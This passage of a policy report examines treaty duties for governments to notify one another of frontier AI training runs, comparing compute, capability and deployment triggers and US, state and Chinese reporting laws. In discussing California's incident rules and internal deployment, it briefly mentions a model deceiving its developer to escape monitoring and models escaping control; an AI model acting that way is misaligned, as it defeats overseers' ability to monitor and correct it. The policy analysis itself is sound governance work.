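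Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid treaty that sets detailed duties from the start on matters where states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this for shipments, requiring the exporting state to notify the importing state and obtain its written consent, and left liability to a later protocol. It is therefore a precedent for putting a notification duty in the parent treaty. Villalobos and Maas also suggest a compulsory list of protocols, perhaps with deadlines, so that states cannot postpone the difficult parts indefinitely. It is less clear whether enough states agree on notice. The common ground that Villalobos and Maas find at the UN concerns human rights, shared benefits and "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, none of which commits a government to announcing a training run.

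### How much of the older procedure the proposals adopt

None of these proposals applies the whole sequence of assessment, notification and consultation to frontier AI. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements published since 2023 and describe none that combines notice between states with consultation. The more detailed schemes include some form of assessment and a power to stop development, but mostly leave out the duties to notify and consult other governments.

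| Step | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | AI safety protocol (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Review of code and data before training | Audits, with model tests during development | Assessment of existing and proposed models by risk |
| Notice to other states | To the United States and China only | None | None |
| Consultation about a particular model | None | None | None |
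| Wait before work begins | Until American and Chinese inspectors approve | No fixed period | Until the developer has a licence, where the tier requires one |
| Power to stop the work | Inspectors before training, the technical body during it | States, after a finding by the institutes | States, under internationally agreed risk limits |

### Modest duties or strong ones

The main argument for modest duties is that more states will accept them. Villalobos and Maas fear that the United States and its allies will write one treaty on model safety while China leads other countries into a second. Vague common obligations might keep both groups in one system, and ambitious governments could still go further at home. A modest duty can also start sooner. Negotiators who rush a detailed treaty may lock in bad rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. Scher and colleagues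 concede that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would risk leaks through inspections.

States may accept a duty because it requires nothing of them. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, praises the Council of Europe's AI convention for its flexibility and its openness to countries worldwide, but expects exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit its effect. Villalobos and Maas add that the convention also exempts work before deployment. A private company's training run could fall under more than one of these exemptions. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others which found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms,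 neither of which is true of a bare duty to notify.

Those who want strong duties point out that notice alone would not stop a reckless training run, since a government could announce it promptly and in full, then let it go ahead. Scher and colleagues want limits that apply before training because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. They doubt that warning other countries would be enough, because attackers may gain the advantage in areas such as biological weapons, or act before defenders are ready. Delay also makes a later treaty harder to enforce. They estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years of talks, a developer would need about one twenty-seventh as much, and could use a facility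 that is much easier to hide.

But even a strong treaty stops nothing if the United States or China refuses to join or later leaves. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give a year's notice and have its large chip clusters removed or disabled, but they acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. States could also abuse a power of approval, which is partly why the International Law Commission gave affected states no veto. The MIRI draft gives a veto to each side's main rival, whose inspectors could delay a training run for commercial or military reasons.

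Notice gives other countries time to protect themselves, and an announced plan is easier to criticise than a secret one. This is a good argument for notice when the countries warned can reduce the risk, as with attacks on vulnerable networks. It is much weaker for loss of control over a superintelligent system, if such a system is possible, because a warning would be of little use to anyone. Notice could even increase the danger if a government that learned of a rival's large training run told its own companies to hurry.

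The two sides agree more on the order of steps than on what the duty should require. The MIRI plan puts advance notice between the United States and China before any negotiation on a ban, so a government can support notice now and still want limits later. The danger is that states stop at notice, since nothing in the hypothetical stages obliges them to continue. The deadlines that Villalobos and Maas suggest for protocols would help a little, although states can miss them.

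Consultation with a short standstill deserves more attention than it has received. A treaty could give notified states 30 days to reply, require the state of origin to answer documented concerns in writing, and extend the standstill once while the states talk. This would demand more than an announcement without requiring the United States and China to give each other a veto, though a government determined to proceed still could.

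## Choosing the trigger: compute, capability or deployment

A treaty that obliges governments to announce planned models has to define which models it covers. Under the 2001 Articles, notice depends on the state of origin's own finding of risk, so a government could keep a model secret by finding the risk too small. The Espoo Convention limits that discretion by listing activities, and most AI proposals seek a measurable equivalent. The word "frontier" is little help because it has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, apply it to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a dangerous model could leave the category once competitors overtook it.

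The main candidates for a trigger are the compute used in training, the model's tested abilities and the act of deploying it.

### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts because it depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, both chosen in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute as a trigger partly for this reason. The risk of a catastrophe is hard to assess directly, whereas a count of operations is objective and available early enough for a government to intervene. A large run also needs thousands of chips from a few suppliers, though whether outsiders could check a reported total is a harder question. Other figures available before training are less useful, because the number of parameters is harder to monitor than compute and data quality has no standard measure.

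The link between compute and danger rests on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them. These laws describe past results, and two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly. Scholefield and colleagues therefore call compute an "initial filter", a phrase from the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. The filter misses some worrying models. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU could still apply its strictest rules for general-purpose models to it. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the American technology think tank ITIF calls compute thresholds blunt and prefers oversight based on performance.

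Training-compute thresholds have become a less reliable filter as developers have found other ways to improve models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* attributes current frontier gains largely to post-training and to inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. It gives the example of OpenAI's resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in which human insight narrowed the search and brute-force computation finished it in 88 hours. A training threshold would not count the computation used in those 88 hours.

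*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a developer can make a model more capable while staying below a training-compute threshold. The developer can let the model make many attempts at a problem, reason at greater length or combine several answers. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ when it can compute more for each answer. Software that gives the model tools and a lasting memory can add further abilities. A developer can also fine-tune a smaller existing model, enlarge it or reuse its parts.

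None of the European, American and British rules that Ansari reviewed imposes a duty based on inference compute, which would be awkward to measure. The total a model uses over its lifetime would mostly reflect its popularity. The amount it is allowed to use on a single task is more closely related to the danger, but that amount varies between users and can change after a government has sent its notice.

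Post-training compute is easier to count. A draft ministerial notice in South Korea includes "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", although developers may leave out work that made no substantial contribution to the model's abilities. BSA (2026), a software industry group, objects that the draft does not define "substantial". A cumulative count also complicates advance notice. Suppose a company plans 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and the threshold is 10²⁶. It reaches the threshold only if post-training adds another 10²⁵, and by then the pre-trained model already exists. A treaty could avoid this by applying the duty to notify to the planned total, including an allowance for post-training.

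### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the compute threshold is a substitute for comparing models directly. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and could use that power to cover ESM3.

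South Korea's figure is ten times higher. It comes from Presidential Decree No. 36053, signed on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. According to BSA, the decree's safety duties apply only to models that meet all three conditions: training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, use of the most advanced technology, and a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. The Asia Business Daily reported at the draft stage that no Korean or foreign model met the compute condition, though the government expected some to do so. A commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, accuses the government of narrowing the law to cover as few companies as possible. The ministry in charge will mostly hold off on fines for at least the first year, according to the International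 Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. BSA expects a government working group to consider whether compute is still the right criterion.

The figure for China is less certain. GCSP reports that a framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶. TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says the main changes are a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that the framework may serve as a technical reference and a foundation for later policy. China Briefing describes a more recent draft standard that sorts AI applications into five security levels and applies the strictest level that fits. Because these documents grade risk, 10²⁶ is better treated as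 a reported reference point than as a threshold in Chinese law.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the compute thresholds in proposed treaties, separating the threshold above which training would be illegal from the lower one above which it would need a licence or monitoring. Besides the schemes of Al Ramiah and colleagues and of Scher and colleagues, it covers *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

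*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, July 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, would combine compute with capability by limiting binding international rules to models in the range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that have demonstrated capability well beyond the previous state of the art. The precedent is bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, when governments left most banking rules to each country and set common ones only for the few banks that could bring down the worldwide financial system. Regulators identify those banks by their size and by judgments about factors such as their complexity and how easily others could replace them. Because compute is becoming a weaker proxy, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would review the threshold on a fixed schedule. The rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber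 or military harm. Stauffacher proposes this scope for a treaty on extreme risks, and its use as a trigger for advance notice is this report's inference.

| Instrument or proposal | Regulated above (FLOP) | Banned above (FLOP) | Other conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10²⁵ | No compute ban | The Commission can designate models below the line |
| South Korea's decree, in force | 10²⁶ | No compute ban | Most advanced technology and wide, significant impact also needed |
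| China's TC260 framework | Near 10²⁶, according to GCSP | None reported | Grades risks |
| ICT4Peace (Stauffacher) | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | No compute ban | Demonstrated capability also needed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Limits on the speed of computing clusters |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Limits on the speed of computing clusters |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ | None given |
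| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | Post-training banned above 10²³; monitoring of clusters above 16 H100 chips |

The same threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP triggers extra safety duties in Europe, a licence requirement in two proposals and a ban in another, so a threshold means little unless the reader knows what it triggers. The European and Korean thresholds create duties that developers owe to a regulator, and a treaty would have to add a requirement to notify other governments. Authors with similar aims choose very different thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti co-wrote an earlier treaty proposal with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, which is one ten-thousandth of the level at which *A Narrow Path* would require a licence.

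Limits on clusters apply to the chips and not to a training run. A government can learn a data centre's capacity before any run begins there, but it cannot tell from the capacity whether the chips will be used to train a model, serve customers or forecast the weather.

### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a model with 10¹² active parameters, the ones it uses to process any one token, and will train it on 3 × 10¹³ tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text and other data. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. The estimate is therefore:

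training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens = 6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This run is 18 times the EU's compute threshold and 1.8 times South Korea's, which is also the reported Chinese reference point. It would be banned under Al Ramiah and colleagues' scheme and under the MIRI draft, whose limit it exceeds by a factor of 180. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would allow it with a licence. It also falls within ICT4Peace's range, so whether it would be covered depends on which figure in that range is chosen as the threshold.

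If better algorithms and data produced the same ability from a tenth of the compute, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would fall below South Korea's threshold, the reported Chinese figure and ICT4Peace's entire range. It would still exceed the EU's threshold and those of both bans, and would still need a licence under Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals. Scher and colleagues estimate that each year's improvements cut the necessary compute by two-thirds. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes a little over two years. After about four years, the same ability would need 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

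Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold must fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous abilities. Yet Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. Ansari notes that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months while the threshold has not changed. The two recommendations conflict because they serve different purposes. A threshold meant to pick out the leading models has to rise as their compute grows, while one meant to mark a fixed ability, such as substantial help with making a pathogen, has to fall as that ability requires less compute.

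A duty based on harm to other states suggests a compute threshold that falls over time. But each reduction would bring in more companies and more states of origin, and smaller facilities are easier to hide. A rising threshold also does less damage in a notification treaty than it would in a ban, because notice is most informative for the leading models, whose capabilities nobody has yet seen. Governments already know roughly what to expect from a cheaper copy of last year's model, although they would not know who had built it.

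Either way, someone has to keep updating the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues report that an earlier treaty draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil has the parties meet at least once a year. States could hardly ratify an amendment every few months. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a regular expert panel and point to the EU, where the Commission can update the threshold without full parliamentary approval.

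### Capability

Under a capability threshold, the duty applies once a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon or break into well-defended networks by itself. This follows the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, and it treats the expensive and efficient models in the example alike. Stauffacher also thinks rival governments may find capability rules easier to negotiate, because they apply equally to American, Chinese and European models.

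Capability tests come too late to trigger notification before a training run, because the model does not yet exist. Developers can test saved copies during training, but post-training may add capabilities later. A treaty could instead use predicted capabilities as the trigger. PauseAI, a campaign group, would cover models that developers expect to exceed GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues note, PauseAI admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule might be hard to enforce.

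Results also depend on how testers prompt the model and how many attempts they allow. Scholefield and colleagues report that changes to the prompts can shift scores significantly. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 92%, and an attacker who can recognise a success has reason to keep trying. A treaty would have to specify the tests, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the inference compute, then update them as methods improved.

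Even a good test can be hard to interpret. Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a non-expert build a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Such a trial might justify halting development, but it is too slow and demanding to trigger a duty to notify. A quicker, easier test would be enough for notification even if it produced some false alarms, because an unnecessary notice does far less harm than an unnecessary ban.

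Company policies are a poor source for the trigger's wording. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies usually test for conditions set in advance. AI developers mostly govern themselves, and they describe both the danger and the response loosely.

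A capability trigger also gives developers a reason to test less, since a company cannot report an ability it has not tested for. BSA warns that South Korea's draft rules on incidents could have a similar effect, because companies that must report every risk that materialises may assess fewer risks. A capability trigger therefore needs a separate rule specifying which models a developer must test.

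### Deployment, inside and outside the company

A public release is easy to observe. The company has to tell customers about the model, so other governments can see afterwards whether they should have received notice. Misuse by the public also begins at release. A release trigger covers a model whose danger comes from its tools or inference compute just as it covers one that took a very large training run.

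Governments are already organising tests around release. GCSP describes pre-release evaluation of frontier models as the strongest point of agreement between countries. It cites the voluntary American scheme for early government access, and work by the Shanghai AI Lab with Concordia, an AI safety organisation, that calls for testing extreme-risk capabilities before release. A treaty could also tie notification to release, provided the duty begins when a company plans the release rather than on launch day.

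A deployment trigger would have to define what counts as a release. A company may give a model to a few customers for months before a general launch, or add powerful tools to a model that is already public. BSA points out that hundreds of applications can use one model. If each application required notice, governments would receive far more notices than they could read, so the duty to notify should apply to the model and to major increases in what it can do without supervision.

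A duty to notify that applies only at release comes too late for some dangers. If a model in internal use escaped into foreign networks, or if thieves took its weights, other states would have received no warning that it existed. A company could also hold back its most capable model indefinitely and never trigger the duty.

Internal deployment could be a separate trigger. Ansari cites research which found that the EU's AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that how those duties would work in practice remains undeveloped. Drafters would first have to separate use from testing, since developers run unfinished models all the time. The trigger could be the first time a company uses a model for its ordinary work or, more narrowly, the point at which the model can change the company's code, start training runs or reach outside networks without a person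 approving each step.

The narrower line would produce fewer notices and is more closely tied to the danger of losing control. It would leave out a model that only advises staff, which a thief might want just as much. Both lines give up the main advantage of a release trigger, which is that people outside the company can see the event. But a duty that ignored internal deployment would exempt models during the period when governments know least about them.

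### Combining the triggers

The South Korean and ICT4Peace schemes each cover a model only if it meets every condition they set. This keeps the number of covered models small, which should help to win support. But both schemes exclude the efficient model in the example, however dangerous it is, because it stays below 10²⁶ FLOP.

ICT4Peace's capability condition would also hinder advance notice. A model cannot demonstrate an ability before training, so notice could come only after the first serious tests. The ability must also go well beyond the previous state of the art, so if a second company matched the leading model six months later, its government might owe no notice, even if the company had much weaker security. Periodic review could correct the compute figure, but it would solve neither problem unless the reviewers could also rewrite the capability condition.

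The EU rules cover a model if it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities because of its compute, or if the Commission designates it because of its capabilities or impact. The efficient model is covered now, and the Commission could still designate a model like it if further progress brought the compute needed below 10²⁵. This flexibility requires an authority with the power to designate models, and the United States and China are unlikely to give an international body that power over their companies. A milder rule would require the state of origin to give notice whenever tests show that a model matches the dangerous capabilities of one that a government has already announced.

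A third approach uses the triggers in sequence. The conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues comes close, since compute determines which models need audits and a later finding of unacceptable risk leads to a pause. A notification treaty could adapt the idea as follows:

1. When a company plans a run above the compute threshold, its government sends other states a short early notice.
2. The company must then run agreed tests during and after training.
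3. If the model shows a listed dangerous ability, the government owes a full assessment and, on request, consultation.
4. The company must finish the tests before internal deployment, so that it cannot put them off until release.

With a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, both versions of the model in the example would require early notice, and the same test results would lead to the same assessment. Negotiators may accept a lower threshold for notice than for a licence or a ban, because the first notice gives nobody the power to stop the run. The threshold would still need to fall as training became more efficient.

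The remaining gap is that nobody has to test a capable model trained below the compute threshold. The treaty could require an assessment whenever the developer or its government learns that a model has a listed ability, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This would help when outside researchers discover that a small model is dangerous, though if it is an open-weight model, the weights might already be public. It would not stop a developer from avoiding tests that could reveal a listed ability.

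The sequence would also produce many early notices about models that turn out to pose no unusual danger. Officials might stop reading them carefully, while rivals would still learn who was planning a large run. A treaty based only on capability would produce fewer and more relevant notices, but they would come after training. If negotiators can agree on just one trigger, compute is the better choice for notice of training, because it is the only one they can apply before the model exists. Capability is the better trigger for a standstill or a power to refuse deployment, since delaying a harmless model is much more damaging than announcing it.

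## Getting the information from private developers

A government can give early notice of a training run based on its compute only if it knows about the run, and in the United States a company can plan and start one without telling any government. Suppose a Californian company plans the run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the worked example, and the United States has promised to notify Britain of such runs. A law must first require the company to report its plan to the US government, which then needs legal authority to pass the report on. Federal officials commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, and in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation provides that authority only if it is based on a power Congress granted. The company must also face a penalty for lying, because Britain will have little to check the report against.

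### The reporting rule of 2023

The United States briefly claimed the power to demand such reports. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies developing or intending to develop certain powerful models had to report ongoing and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports quarterly. Companies would have had to declare any covered training run planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days.

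This came close to what a notification treaty would need. The Act punishes wilful refusal to supply information, and a separate federal law makes it a crime to lie to an agency about something material. The Act also protects information that a company asks to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. A president could probably have sent a summary to an ally, but only after making that finding.

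Critics doubted that a law about defence production could support routine reporting on commercial software. The courts never settled the point, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished its regulation.

### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. This first, restricted release may come well before the public launch.

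Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order in May. He postponed the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). A commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, puts the review period in the leaked draft at 90 days.

The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside it. The secrecy also makes a treaty harder to verify. If Britain received no notice for six months, it could not tell whether no American model had crossed the threshold or the US government had withheld notice of one.

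The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence. An article in Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created one anyway, because it invokes no statute. The order does not penalise developers that decline to take part, although the general law against lying to a federal agency would still apply to those that do. Voluntary testing predates the order. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that since 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic have offered models to the Commerce Department's testing centre before release.

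In practice the government has pressed companies to restrict access to new models. On 12 June the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from the rest, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

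That seems a fair description of the effect, but it is a poor foundation for an international duty. The legal basis is doubtful. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained fit for restricting models, partly because the administration had rescinded the planned control category for model weights in May 2025. The rules are also secret. The White House met its August deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

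### California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the federal government, three states have published, compulsory rules, though these mostly concern the use and release of models. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The rules cover the run in the example but not the efficient version, which uses 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

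The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report, including summaries of their risk assessments, before or when they deploy a new model. Foreign governments can read both documents, but the report may not appear until launch day. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it gives outsiders the model to use, so using it internally or letting outsiders test it does not trigger the report.

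A large developer must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Officials may learn from these summaries about a powerful model unknown to the public, which they could not do under any of the release-based rules. But a summary can arrive long after staff began using the model, and it covers only the assessments that the company chose to carry out or promised in its own framework.

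Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without injury, but only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Existing international law most firmly supports a warning about a stolen or escaped model, yet under California's rules the authorities may not learn of a theft until someone is hurt.

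New York's RAISE Act, which took its final form in March 2026 and applies from January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits. SB 315 also has a 72-hour deadline and requires regular summaries on internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

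New York and Illinois come slightly closer to requiring notice before training. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Illinois has a similar rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the state Senate first passed, requires the statement to list the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but nothing about its next training run. Both laws let a state agency prescribe the statement's form and contents, so adding a question about planned runs would in principle be a small change. A developer could still argue in court that the authority to collect contact details does not cover its research plans.

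California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The fine, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. New York and the Illinois Senate text set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For the leading developers it is a far smaller share, and probably too little to matter if an honest report would delay a launch.

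There is no clear way to share any of this information with foreign governments. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list includes no foreign government. This permission does not cover the summaries on internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see, so the documents most useful for advance notice are the hardest to pass on. The Illinois Senate text names the same recipients for incident reports. New York's office may weigh trade secrets and national security before it transmits a report, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A state that wanted to warn Britain would ordinarily have to go through the federal government, which has no duty to forward the warning.

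### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace these informal arrangements with a statute. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems. It wants a law that sets clear requirements for frontier models and lets the executive temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law could give the US government better information about American companies, but officials would still need permission to share it with anyone abroad, which the Center's outline does not mention.

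### Filing in China

China has required filing for longer, but only for services offered to the public. Under the Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation, in force since March 2022, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of starting it. The filing identifies the provider, the field of application and the type of algorithm, and includes a self-assessment. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) extended this requirement to generative AI services that can influence the public in the same ways, and added a security assessment. In practice, regulators have expected developers to register these services before launch, and the assessments focus on content, such as banned political material and discrimination.

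The Interim Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese company could therefore train a model and use it internally without filing anything under these rules. For services the measures cover, inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm, a stronger power than any of the three American states has given its officials.

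The penalties for false filings are small. The authorities can cancel the filing and, in serious cases, suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential and may not "illegally" provide them to others. That wording does not rule out a lawful transfer abroad, which the central government could presumably authorise, but neither set of rules provides for one.

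| Regime | Information before training | Authority to pass it abroad | Penalty for false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule (revoked) | Yes, up to six months ahead | Probably, after a finding by the president | Criminal, under general federal law |
| US order of June 2026 | Only if a developer volunteers it | None in the order | Criminal, under general federal law |
| California | No | No foreign recipient named | Up to $1 million |
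| New York | Company registration only | No foreign recipient named | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (Senate text) | Company registration only | No foreign recipient named | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's filing rules | No | None in the rules | Cancelled filing, fine of up to 100,000 yuan |

### When a developer tells a foreign government directly

A company could share information directly with foreign governments, without going through its own. Leading developers have voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release, which gave Britain earlier and better information than any of the laws above would have provided.

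The arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times (2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).

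The official's reason has some merit, because if a model can find flaws in widely used software, each additional recipient before the repairs is another possible leak. But Britain runs much of the same software and has the same need to repair it. The episode involved close allies and lasted only a few weeks, but a request was enough to cause it, with no published order or right of appeal. A treaty that relied on direct access would at least have to forbid the home government from obstructing it, or limit how long that government's own review can delay others' access.

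### The powers a government would need

A government that had to meet an international duty of advance notice would need legal power to:

1. require a report from any company that plans a run above the threshold, before the run starts;
2. demand test results and inspect records during training and internal use, including after a theft that has not yet hurt anyone;
3. send specified information to specified foreign recipients, despite trade-secret and confidentiality rules;
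4. punish false reports and deliberate omissions heavily enough to matter to a very rich company;
5. delay the run or release, if the treaty includes a standstill.

The first four would also make it much easier for a state to show due diligence. In the United States, all five almost certainly need an act of Congress, because courts increasingly expect clear statutory authority for major new regulation. The power to delay is the most open to legal challenge. If courts treat publishing a model as protected speech, a law that delays it will need clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review. Requiring a confidential report does not restrict publication, although a company might still object that this compels it to speak.

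Developers also object to the work involved. A short notice about a planned training run should take little effort, since the company has to estimate its compute anyway, but overlapping rules are a nuisance. A developer would have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead, and the Illinois Senate text has a similar provision. A good federal statute could reduce the paperwork and give the federal government information to share with other countries.

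The worry about candour is more serious. A company that faces fines for misleading statements may let its lawyers write the risk assessment, or avoid putting doubts on paper. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, whereas they have let the British institute, which does not regulate them, test their models for years. Sharing the information with foreign recipients would make the problem worse, since an engineer's frank note about a weakness might reach a rival state's intelligence service.

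Confidentiality and the exception for good faith help a little, but splitting the information between two channels would probably help more. The compulsory report could be limited to facts that are hard to spin, such as planned compute, dates and test scores, with heavy penalties for falsifying them. Staff could then discuss their doubts with a testing institute that had no power to fine the company and no duty to send its working notes abroad. American aviation has used a similar division since the 1970s. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before the regulator sees anything. Anonymity would be harder to offer in AI, because a handful of companies make the leading models and a description of the problem may identify the developer.

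## Choosing who receives the notification

A law that lets American officials report a planned training run to foreign governments must also specify which governments receive the report. The report could go to the states the model is likely to affect, to all states, to a small group of trusted states, or to an international body.

### Why "affected states" is a poor guide

Because a frontier model can do harm in any country, the 2001 Articles' rule of notifying affected states would require notifying almost every state. A government that doesn't want to notify anyone can also use the same fact to argue that no particular state is at risk.

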